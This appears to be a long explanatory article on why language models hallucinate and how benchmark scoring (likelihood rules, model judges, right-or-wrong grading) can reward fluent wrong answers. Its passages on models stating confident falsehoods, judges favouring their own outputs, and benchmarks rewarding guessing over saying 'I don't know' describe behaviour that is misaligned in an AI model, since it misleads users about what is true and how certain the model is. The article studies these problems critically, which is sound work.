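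A model lowers its cross-entropy by predicting what people would write. People who start a sentence about a birthday usually know the date and state it, so a well-trained model gives nearly all its probability to dates and very little to "I don't know", even when it hasn't learned the right date. Like the wrong drug dose in the earlier example, this gap in its knowledge has little effect on the average loss over a long article.

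In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The paper shows why training on cross-entropy would produce them even if the training data contained no errors.

### Writing a valid text and recognizing one

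The proof divides all plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. It assumes that the training data come from a distribution p that contains only valid texts. The error rate of a base model q is the total probability that q gives to E.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid texts with a classification task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a program sees a text and has to decide whether it is valid. Half of the test texts come from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do this task. It accepts a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If A is the set of texts the model accepts, then:

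error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

δ = |q(A) − p(A)|

The classifier can go wrong by accepting errors or by rejecting valid texts. Each half of the test has a weight of one half, so twice the misclassification rate is the share of errors it accepts plus the share of real text it rejects. Both shares force the model to write errors:

- Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier accepts 5% of all errors, the model therefore writes those errors at least 5% of the time.
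- If the classifier rejects 20% of real text, the model gives the rejected texts a total probability of at least 20% minus δ. The valid texts among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

The correction |V|/|E| is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. Suppose each plausible text states a birthday for one of 1,000 people. With 365 possible birthdays, there are 1,000 valid texts and 364,000 errors. Real text states each true birthday equally often, and the training data contain 800 of them. A model gives each of those 800 true statements the correct probability of 0.001 and spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people.

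Each of those 73,000 statements has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The classifier therefore accepts no errors but rejects 20% of real text, so its misclassification rate is 10%. With δ equal to zero, the bound is 20% minus 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

### Why training drives δ towards zero

The bound would allow a model to make no errors if δ were large enough. In the example, the model could write more often about the 800 people whose birthdays it has learned, and less often about the other 200. The loss would then rise:

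| Probability on the 800 learned birthdays | False statements | Increase in loss (nats per statement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 19.9% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 10.0% | 0.044 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.429 |
| 1.00 | 0% | infinite |

Kalai and colleagues prove the general version by rescaling the model's probabilities. Multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, then divide all the probabilities by their new total so that they add up to 1 again. The cross-entropy becomes:

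L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln[1 + (s − 1) q(A)]

At s = 1, the slope of this function is q(A) − p(A), so δ is the absolute value of the slope. If δ is not zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, and training will tend to find it if the network is flexible enough to make that kind of change. The argument applies to any model trained to fit a distribution of text by minimizing cross-entropy, whether or not it predicts one token at a time.

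A δ of zero is a weak form of calibration, since it only requires the model to write texts above a single threshold as often as people do. A model that gave all 365,000 statements the same probability would meet this condition, although 99.7% of its statements would be false.

The table also shows that two models with nearly the same loss can differ by a factor of two in how often they state falsehoods. The best model in the example has a loss of 8.09 nats per statement, and halving its error rate would raise the loss by only 0.5%, to 8.13.

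### Facts that appear only once

In the example, we know that the data leave 20% of the birthdays unsettled. For real training data, Kalai and colleagues estimate this share from the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by the number of training examples. "I don't know" does not count as an answer.

The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Removing a random statement from the training data removes its fact entirely only if the statement was a singleton, so the singleton rate is the chance that a statement's fact appears in none of the others. It should also be close to the chance that the next statement from the same source contains a new fact. Suppose that ten statements mention one person's birthday five times, another's three times and two more people's once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, because it is a share of the ten statements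 rather than the four people, and about 20% of further statements should concern someone new.

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, meaning that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on N examples satisfies:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, m is 364 and the second term is 0.5%. The third term depends heavily on the amount of data. With a billion examples, the third term is also 0.5%, so a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero imply an error rate of at least 19%. With a million examples, the term is 12%, and the lower bound on the error rate falls to about 8%.

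If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Their theorem counts errors on questions that come up as often as they do in the training data, and the unavoidable errors are on questions that the data never answer. The model won't necessarily get the facts that appear once wrong, since it has seen them and may have memorized them.

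They also describe an efficient algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be much higher. Facts that many documents repeat, such as Einstein's birthday, rarely cause errors. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), makes the same distinction between one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, and recurring patterns such as grammar, which do not.

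A model can also make errors on patterns that are clear in the data if its design cannot represent them. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability both times. If the two openings are equally common and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", it produces the wrong one half the time, however much data it has.

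Counting letters is a similar case. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The error probably arises in part because the model processes tokens such as "EEP" instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spells the word first and counts correctly.

### How a model can avoid these errors

The theorem does not prove that every language model must hallucinate. A model that perfectly matched the distribution of clean data would make no errors, but it would need an unrealistic amount of data. The program described earlier that prints stored training documents would also make no errors if those documents were accurate, but its loss on new text is infinite.

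The practical alternative is to abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers what it can using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, makes the same point.

Abstaining increases δ. Suppose the birthday model writes "I don't know" about each of the 200 people whose birthdays can't be determined from the data, and real text never does this. All of the model's output is above the threshold, compared with 80% of real text, so δ is 0.2 and the lower bound on errors disappears. The model's loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to 200 true statements that appear in real text.

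That failure of calibration doesn't harm someone asking questions. The model doesn't match how often people state birthdays, but its confidence in its answers can still exactly match how often they are correct. The theorem therefore shows that avoiding errors conflicts with imitating text. It leaves open whether a system can both avoid falsehoods and express its uncertainty accurately.

Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, which can move a model away from imitation. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Falsehoods persist after post-training, which Kalai and colleagues attribute largely to benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

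### Tests of the singleton rate

Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version of the theorem, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They called the singleton rate the monofact rate. They acknowledged that real documents contain several facts each, which might make errors less common than the theorem suggests. They also noted that the theorem does not explain invented references to books and articles, because most real references appear more than once.

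Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 records of a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. An error rate below the singleton rate is consistent with the theorem, because its lower bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

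They next fine-tuned small pre-trained models on invented biographies. Towards the end of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each to make the models overconfident about those facts. For T5-small, with a singleton rate of 28%, this reduced hallucinations by about 40%. The model's accuracy in completing facts on request stayed about the same. Ordinary training would have continued to improve that accuracy slowly, but with many more hallucinations.

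This fits the idea that a model can make fewer errors by becoming less well calibrated, but the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the model. In two GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. These results are more relevant because GPT-2 has the decoder-only design of most current language models. The theorem does not predict that timing should matter. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

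### False guesses and true ones

Miscalibration alone does not prevent errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call its innovation rate. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, so almost all the probability a model gives to unseen statements goes to falsehoods, whether or not the model is calibrated. For statements about people's birthdays, the false share is 364/365. More training data cannot remove the errors as long as the model keeps making statements it has not seen.

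They also point out that this framework defines truth only by the source of the data. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that isn't in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. This is harmless for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, since nobody can work out an unseen birthday, but in science an unseen statement can be a discovery.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, therefore drop the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They suppose that the data make some statements plausible without settling them, so that each has a probability of being true between α and β. If γ is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often the model makes each statement, then:

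true guesses / false guesses = γ / (1 − γ)

The ratio of true to false guesses lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). For example, if every candidate has a 10% to 25% chance of being true, the model makes between 3 and 9 false guesses for each true one. Under these assumptions, the singleton rate limits discoveries as well as errors, because both come from the probability that a model gives to unseen statements.

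In one set of experiments, models generated chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The correct answers were published after the models' training data were collected. Models fine-tuned on data with a higher singleton rate found more of these answers in both fields, and differences in data variety did not explain the gain. Removing all singletons from training data might therefore reduce useful guesses as well as false ones.

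### Errors about facts the model has seen

The arguments so far concern questions that the training data leave open. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a setting with no such questions. The training data contain every fact, every other statement counts as false, and the model only has to give each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. It could do this perfectly if it remembered all the facts, but its memory is limited.

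They prove that the memory needed per fact, when facts are very rare among plausible statements, is:

bits per fact = KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N)

Here μ_K is the distribution of the model's confidence scores on facts, and μ_N is the distribution on non-facts. The pair is chosen to need the least memory for a given level of error. If a model accepts every fact and a share ε of non-facts, the divergence of μ_K from μ_N is log₂(1/ε). An ε of 1% therefore takes 6.6 bits per fact, and each further bit halves the number of false statements the model accepts. With 364 wrong dates for each person, a model with an ε of 1% still accepts about 3.6 wrong dates per person.

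A short checksum works in much the same way. A program can store a few bits computed from each fact and accept any statement that produces matching bits. It never rejects a fact, but it also accepts some false statements whose bits match by accident.

A model with limited memory minimizes log loss by giving every fact and some non-facts the same high confidence, and giving all other non-facts zero confidence. Guo and Li found this pattern in small Transformers trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on artificial IDs and on book numbers (ISBNs).

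Real models have billions of parameters, so memory is not obviously the limit. Guo and Li argue that training tends to limit pure memorization, and that language and reasoning take priority over random facts because those skills reduce the loss more. Their account also explains why letting a model look facts up in a database helps, since the model then doesn't have to store them.

### Falsehoods that the data repeat

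All of these results assume accurate training data. If the data contain a popular myth, a lower loss can mean more false answers.

Suppose 70% of the texts that answer a certain question repeat a myth and 30% give the truth. A model that has not learned which is more common might give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. The best possible predictor gives the myth a probability of 70% and has a loss of 0.88 bits, so improving the prediction raises the share of false answers from 50% to 70%. Greedy decoding raises it to 100%. A model that gave the truth a probability of 95% would have a loss of 3.05 bits.

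More data from the same source would not help, because the model has already learned the source correctly. In the birthday example, by contrast, the model errs because its data contain too little about the answer.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark published by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans in 2022, tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. The largest base models of that time were generally the least truthful on it, as expected if better prediction means better imitation. Kalai and colleagues cite it as evidence that models reproduce errors in their training data. They also cite studies in which post-training made models repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories less often. Unlike an unknown birthday, the correct answer to a question about a popular myth is usually in the training data too, so post-training can raise the probability of an answer the model already has.

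### Perplexity and factual accuracy in privately trained models

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) compares perplexity with factual accuracy directly. Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect a model, typically by adding random noise to the gradients. Smaller values of the parameter ε give stronger protection, and an infinite ε gives none.

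GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 231 on science and 124 on AI that were not in its original training data. The fine-tuned models then wrote an article for each of these titles. FActScore, an automatic measure of accuracy, splits a text into separate claims and gives the percentage supported by a reference source, here the original article. The table shows averages over topics.

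| Fine-tuning | FActScore, AI articles | FActScore, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.9 | 51.9 |
| No privacy | 37.5 | 56.1 |
| ε = 16 | 33.6 | 53.6 |
| ε = 8 | 31.4 | 53.6 |

On many of the science topics, the private model with ε = 16 had a lower perplexity than the model trained without privacy. But its average FActScore was also lower, so choosing between them by perplexity would often have favoured the less accurate model. On the AI articles, the model with ε = 8 was no more accurate than the base model, even though its training loss had fallen steadily.

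The differences in accuracy are small, and the difference between no privacy and ε = 16 on the AI articles was not statistically significant. FActScore also uses a language model to judge the claims, and its judgments of whether the source supports a claim agreed only weakly to moderately with those of human readers. But the readers found the same tendency. In the more accurate articles about AI, they gave the unprotected model's claims an average truth rating of 0.51 and the private model's claims 0.43.

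These results come from models trained with deliberately added noise, which flattens their next-token distributions. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that this flattening moves probability towards incorrect alternatives. The results show that perplexity and factual accuracy can diverge in real models, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### What a model's probabilities reveal about truth

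The probabilities of a calibrated base model contain information about whether an answer is right. If the model gives one date a probability of 0.95 for one person's birthday but spreads the probability for another person's birthday over the whole year, its answer for the first person is much more likely to be correct. However, uncertainty about the fact is hard to separate from uncertainty about the wording. If a model puts all its probability on one date but might write that date in four equally likely ways, its answers have an entropy of 2 bits even though they all give the same date.

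Semantic entropy removes this effect by measuring uncertainty over meanings. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) log₂ P(meaning)

The four wordings of one date form a single group, so their semantic entropy is zero. Ten samples of an unknown birthday will usually give ten or nearly ten different dates. Ten different dates have a semantic entropy of 3.3 bits. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used the method to detect hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*.

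It is designed to catch confabulations. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes these as answers that a model gives without enough knowledge to support them, so they are arbitrary and often change from one attempt to the next. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai fit this description.

Another method is to have the model assess its own answer. The program gives the model a question and a proposed answer, prompts it to judge whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of "True" from the next-token distribution. This measure, known as P(true), needs only one further prediction and depends less directly on the original answer's wording than perplexity does.

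*HalluGuard* (2026) compared these measures on RAGTruth, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, using several models of different sizes. The paper's own detector did best. Semantic entropy and P(true) generally detected false content modestly better than perplexity did, but none of the three was reliable.

Neither semantic entropy nor P(true) can detect a falsehood that a model states consistently and confidently. If a model repeats a popular myth in every sample, the semantic entropy is zero, and P(true) may be high because the same training data shaped both the answer and the assessment. Ramesh and colleagues found that their private models also tended to repeat the same false claims, so comparing samples would miss some of those errors.

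Guo and Li's result also limits what a confidence cutoff can do. If a model with limited memory gives some non-facts exactly the same confidence as facts, any cutoff that rejects those non-facts also rejects the facts.

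## How correctness is scored and where fluent wrong answers pass

A model's probabilities don't reliably show whether its answer is true, so most benchmarks compare the answer with something outside the model, such as an answer key, a set of tests or a judge's opinion. The main kinds of score use different inputs and fail in different ways.

| Score | What goes in | What it checks | How it can go wrong |
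|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The model's answer and a reference answer | Whether the two strings are the same | "3/2" fails if the key has "1.5" |
| Program tests | Code the model wrote | Whether the code passes the tests | Bad code passes if the tests miss the bug, and a faulty test rejects good code |
| Claim-by-claim checking | A text the model wrote and a source | The share of claims that the source supports | The share ignores whatever the text leaves out |
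| Multiple choice by likelihood | A question, fixed options and the model's probabilities | Whether the right option has the best score | The result depends on the rule for comparing options |
| Sentence pairs by likelihood | Two similar sentences and the model's probabilities | Whether the acceptable sentence is more probable | The model can prefer the right sentence for an irrelevant reason |
| Human or model judge | The model's answer, instructions and sometimes a reference | Whether the judge approves of it or prefers it to another | A fluent wrong answer can pass |

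When multiple-choice questions and sentence pairs are scored by likelihood, a program calculates the probability the model gives to each text supplied by the benchmark, then counts how often the right text gets the highest probability. The model doesn't write anything itself. Papers report the result as accuracy, but it has several of the same problems as likelihood.

### Multiple choice by likelihood

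Researchers commonly give multiple-choice questions to a base model in one of two formats. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, illustrates both with a question about what the Earth's core is mainly made of. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the program computes the probability of each option ("basalt", "iron", "magma" or "quartz") as a continuation of the prompt. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt also lists the options with letters, and the program compares the probabilities of the letters. Small base models often haven't learned to use the letters, so researchers usually test them with the cloze format, which is closer to ordinary text prediction.

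The cloze format needs a rule for comparing options of different lengths. Suppose the question is "Do penguins fly?" and the options are "no", which is one token with a surprisal of 2 bits, and "yes, but only in winter", which is six tokens with a total surprisal of 9 bits. Suppose also that after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:", without the question, their surprisals are 6 and 12 bits.

| Rule | "no" | "yes, but only in winter" | Option chosen |
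|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total surprisal | 2 bits | 9 bits | "no" |
| Lowest surprisal per token | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | "yes, but only in winter" |
| Lowest surprisal per character | 1 bit | 0.39 bits | "yes, but only in winter" |
| Largest drop in surprisal due to the question | 4 bits | 3 bits | "no" |

Every row uses the same model and probabilities, but two rules mark the model right and the other two mark it wrong. Total surprisal favours short options, because every extra token adds to the sum. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but favours long options that are easy to predict once they have started, so padding a wrong answer with predictable words improves its score. The last rule uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of an option's probability given the question divided by its probability without the question.

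Averaging per token also makes the result depend on the tokenizer, as with perplexity. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) points out that dividing by bytes avoids this.

No rule is best on every benchmark. Gu and colleagues compared the four rules on 15 base models and ten benchmarks. Dividing by characters gave the highest accuracy for all 15 models on HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage. PMI was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. *OLMES* therefore fixes one rule for each benchmark, which keeps scores comparable and usually lowers accuracy by less than a point compared with choosing the best rule for each model.

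The format can matter even more than the rule. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a public leaderboard that used the cloze format gave Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B nearly equal scores, 59.4 and 60.2. With the multiple-choice format, Gu and colleagues measured 67.3 and 79.3.

Such choices can also change which training data a developer prefers. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) ranked six Norwegian models with 2 billion parameters, identical except for their training text, using two reasonable set-ups. The first used the cloze format, total probability and accuracy. The second used the multiple-choice format, division by characters and the probability of the right answer. The set-ups also averaged the tasks differently. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order.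 The model trained on the web collection MADLAD-400 came first in one ranking and last in the other.

To decide which set-ups to trust, researchers looked for scores that rise steadily during training, stand clearly above chance and rank models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. When set-ups differed only in the metric, the probability of the right answer met these criteria better 93% of the time for the small models, and accuracy did 6% of the time. Accuracy doesn't change until the right option overtakes the others, so it misses gradual progress. For three larger models, probability did better 63% of the time and accuracy 37%.

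Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a steady signal may not be valid. Scoring only the probability of the right answer ignores the other options, so the score can rise during training even if the wrong options become more probable just as quickly. A model that has only learned what answers usually look like would improve on this measure.

Training a model to answer questions doesn't necessarily make it better at ranking the options. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) fine-tuned small models to output the label of the right answer. The same models were consistently less accurate when scored by the probabilities they gave to the full text of each option than when scored by the label they output.

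### Competition between wordings

A multiple-choice question lists one wording of each answer, but a language model spreads its probability over every wording. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and has to choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But a model that correctly predicts some kind of bath will give much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, so "whirlpool bath" may end up less probable than "puddle". GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A."

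This is the problem that semantic entropy addresses by grouping answers with the same meaning. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings would solve it here too, but nobody can list them all. Holtzman and colleagues use PMI instead:

score(y) = log [ P(y | question) / P(y | neutral prompt) ]

A rare wording has a low probability in both the numerator and the denominator, so its rarity largely cancels out. The neutral prompt should suit the task. For example, it is just the word "because" for a question about why a bar closed.

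Depending on the size of the model, the rule was best or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of the benchmarks tested, but the exceptions are large. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, for the largest GPT-3 model without worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Total probability | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
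| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

GPT-2 wrote HellaSwag's wrong options, and many are on topic but strange in themselves. The strangeness lowers their probability with or without the context, so PMI cancels out a useful clue. ARC-Easy seems to favour stock phrases that are probable even without the question. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 62.2% using only the general probabilities of "yes" and "no", without the question. With the question, it scored 58.5% by total probability and 53.5% by PMI.

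Holtzman and colleagues also tried to show that competition between wordings caused the errors. They used COPA, a benchmark of causes and effects, and swapped the two parts of each sentence. In the original order, the program compared "it was crowded" with "it was 3 AM" as endings of "The bar closed because". In the swapped order, it compared how probable each reason made the ending "the bar closed". Both options then lead to the same string, so no wording can take probability from another. "It was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30 AM" are both good answers, but in the original order their log-probabilities were about −16 and about −20. In the swapped order, both gave the ending a log-probability of about −12.

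Holtzman and colleagues conclude that wording competition was the main reason the simpler rules did worse than PMI. The overall scores only weakly support this. Swapping the sentences raised accuracy under total-probability scoring for four of the eight models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. The largest model fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, compared with the 89.2% it reached with PMI in the original order. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the swapped sentences are less natural, which could hide some of the benefit.

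Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit how much damage competition can do. Add up the probabilities of all the listed options and call the total M. Everything that other wordings could have taken is in the remainder, 1 − M. Competition therefore cannot have changed the model's choice if:

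1 − M < P(top option) − P(second option)

For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, 0.10 remains. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would total only 0.45.

Listing the options in the prompt and giving a worked example or two raises M. With two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' predictions on any of three benchmarks. But removing the competition didn't always improve accuracy. For some base models, including OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model, showing the options raised M but substantially lowered accuracy, perhaps because these models had learned which strings to produce but not how to choose among them.

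Choosing the option with the highest PMI amounts to choosing the one that makes the question most probable. The possible questions share that probability, so an option that answers many of them gets a lower score. PMI generally reduced accuracy for models that benefited from seeing the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore expected PMI to become less useful as more models received instruction tuning.

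### Sentence pairs and the words that decide them

Sentence pairs avoid much of this problem because the two sentences in each pair are almost identical. BLiMP, a widely used collection, contains pairs such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The model gets a point if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

Length still matters if the sentences have different numbers of tokens. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) compares total log-likelihoods on BLiMP, while *CxMP* (2026), a benchmark about the meanings of grammatical constructions, divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. GPT-5's probabilities were not available, so *CxMP* prompted the model to choose the more likely text. That choice may not match the probabilities the model would give to the two texts, so the GPT-5 scores measure something slightly different.

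A model can also pick the right sentence without relying on the words that make it right. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tested for this in four base models of 3 to 7 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Mistral 0.3 and Qwen 2.5. They used two sets of pairs from BLiMP, pairs of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences from the DUST benchmark, and pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other reverses it.

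The researchers put both sentences of a pair into one prompt, which correctly labelled one as grammatical (or ambiguous, or a stereotype) and the other as its opposite. A second prompt swapped the sentences, so the labels were wrong. The model was scored as correct if the prompt with the right labels had the lower perplexity. The researchers then compared the perplexity of each token in the two prompts and calculated how much of the total difference came from the pivotal tokens, the words that determine which label is right, such as "herself" and "himself".

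The pivotal tokens mattered more than other tokens on every task. On DUST, they sometimes accounted for the whole difference. On BLiMP and the stereotype pairs, their share by the main measure never exceeded about 50%, and for the stereotypes the final full stops also contributed. High accuracy on a task did not coincide with a high share for the pivotal tokens. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models partly rely on cues other than the expected ones.

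The 50% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may come from the formula. The measure takes the average share per pivotal token and subtracts the median share of all the tokens, which is usually close to zero. The BLiMP pairs have two pivotal tokens, whose shares add up to at most 100%, so their average is at most 50%. A score near 50% could therefore mean that the two words explain almost all of the difference. A check with nonsense words also suggests that the measure can understate how much the pivotal words explain. One sentence in each pair contained a single real word, which should have explained the whole difference, but the measure reached only about 60%.

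The choice of perplexity over surprisal also affects the result. A token's perplexity is 1/p, where p is its probability, so it rises steeply as p approaches zero. If the probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, perplexity rises by 1,000, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 adds only 8. In surprisal, the second change is larger (2.3 bits against 1). Prins and colleagues chose perplexity to capture such spikes at the pivotal words, but a rare word elsewhere in the sentence can also produce one.

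Even so, the study gives good reason to check where a difference comes from before treating a correct choice as evidence of a skill. The stereotype pairs are the hardest to interpret, since a model's choice might reasonably depend on the meaning of the whole sentence instead of one noun.

### Human and model judges

Longer answers usually have no single correct wording, so researchers often ask people or language models to judge them. Fluency is easier to judge than factual accuracy, which takes time and knowledge to check.

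In the 2023 paper *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned weaker open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the resulting models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But more targeted tests showed that, on tasks the imitation data did not cover well, the fine-tuned models had closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. They had picked up ChatGPT's style without its factual accuracy. These models are now old, but judges can still make the same mistake whenever they see only a confident, well-organized answer.

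The effect on a benchmark score is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are right, *r* the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then:

score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a judge rejects 10% of right answers from either of two models. The plainer model is right 75% of the time, and the judge accepts 5% of its mistakes, so it scores 68.8%. The more fluent model is right only 70% of the time, but the judge accepts 30% of its mistakes, so it scores higher, at 72%.

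If researchers check a sample of the judgments by hand, they can estimate *r* and *f* and work backwards:

a = (score − f) / (1 − r − f)

This recovers 75% and 70% only if evaluators estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model, because an average would obscure how those rates differ between models.

Automatic metrics built on language models also have blind spots. In another 2023 paper, *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, Tianxing He and colleagues damaged good texts and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. BERTScore, which compares a text with a reference using a model's internal features, was poor at judging summaries that ended too early. With GPT-2 as its encoder, MAUVE barely responded to errors at the beginning or in the middle of a text.

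Model judges may also favour predictable text. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4 had a significant bias towards its own answers. They also found that models rated answers with low perplexity higher than people did, whether or not the models had written them. This suggests that models' preference for their own answers is part of a more general preference for familiar text.

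The finding is a correlation, so something that accompanies low perplexity, such as a standard layout, may be raising the ratings. But if the explanation is right, replacing a benchmark's perplexity score with a model judge does not completely remove the reward for predictable text. Using a judge from a different company may not fully remove it either, since answers that are predictable to one model are often predictable to others trained on similar data.

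A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers need an independent standard of quality to measure bias. If people prefer a model's answers 60% of the time and the model itself prefers them 75% of the time, only the extra 15 points are a sign of bias. For mathematics, an answer key can provide this standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies the harder case of open-ended tasks and explores reducing self-preference by changing the style of the responses or the post-training data.

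Judges can also favour longer answers or the answer in a particular position. A simple remedy for position bias is to show every pair in both orders or to randomize the order, as *CxMP* did for GPT-5. Randomizing doesn't reduce bias toward longer or more familiar answers, because changing the order doesn't change an answer's length or familiarity.

Even questions with a clear answer key can need a judge. Mathematics benchmarks often use a language model to decide whether an answer such as 3/2 is equivalent to 1.5. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

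### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even a perfect judge can encourage false answers if the grading scheme gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. Under the usual scheme, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with probability *c* of being right has an expected score of *c*, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever *c* is above zero.

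Suppose a test asks for 365 birthdays that a model has no way of knowing. A model that guesses gets about 1 point and states about 364 falsehoods, but the leaderboard ranks it above a model that says it doesn't know, which gets 0 points and states no falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues looked for this scheme in ten benchmarks prominent in 2025. They took eight from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Nine of the ten graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 to 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 to 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors. An "I don't know"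 could therefore score lower than an answer containing factual errors.

Ten prominent benchmarks are not a representative sample. HELM includes hundreds of tests, and on some of them "I don't know" is the correct answer. But developers focus mostly on the leading benchmarks, so a few tests that reward honesty may have little influence on how they train their models. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive to guess exists, but they do not measure how many of the falsehoods that remain after post-training result from it.

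They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer is then:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

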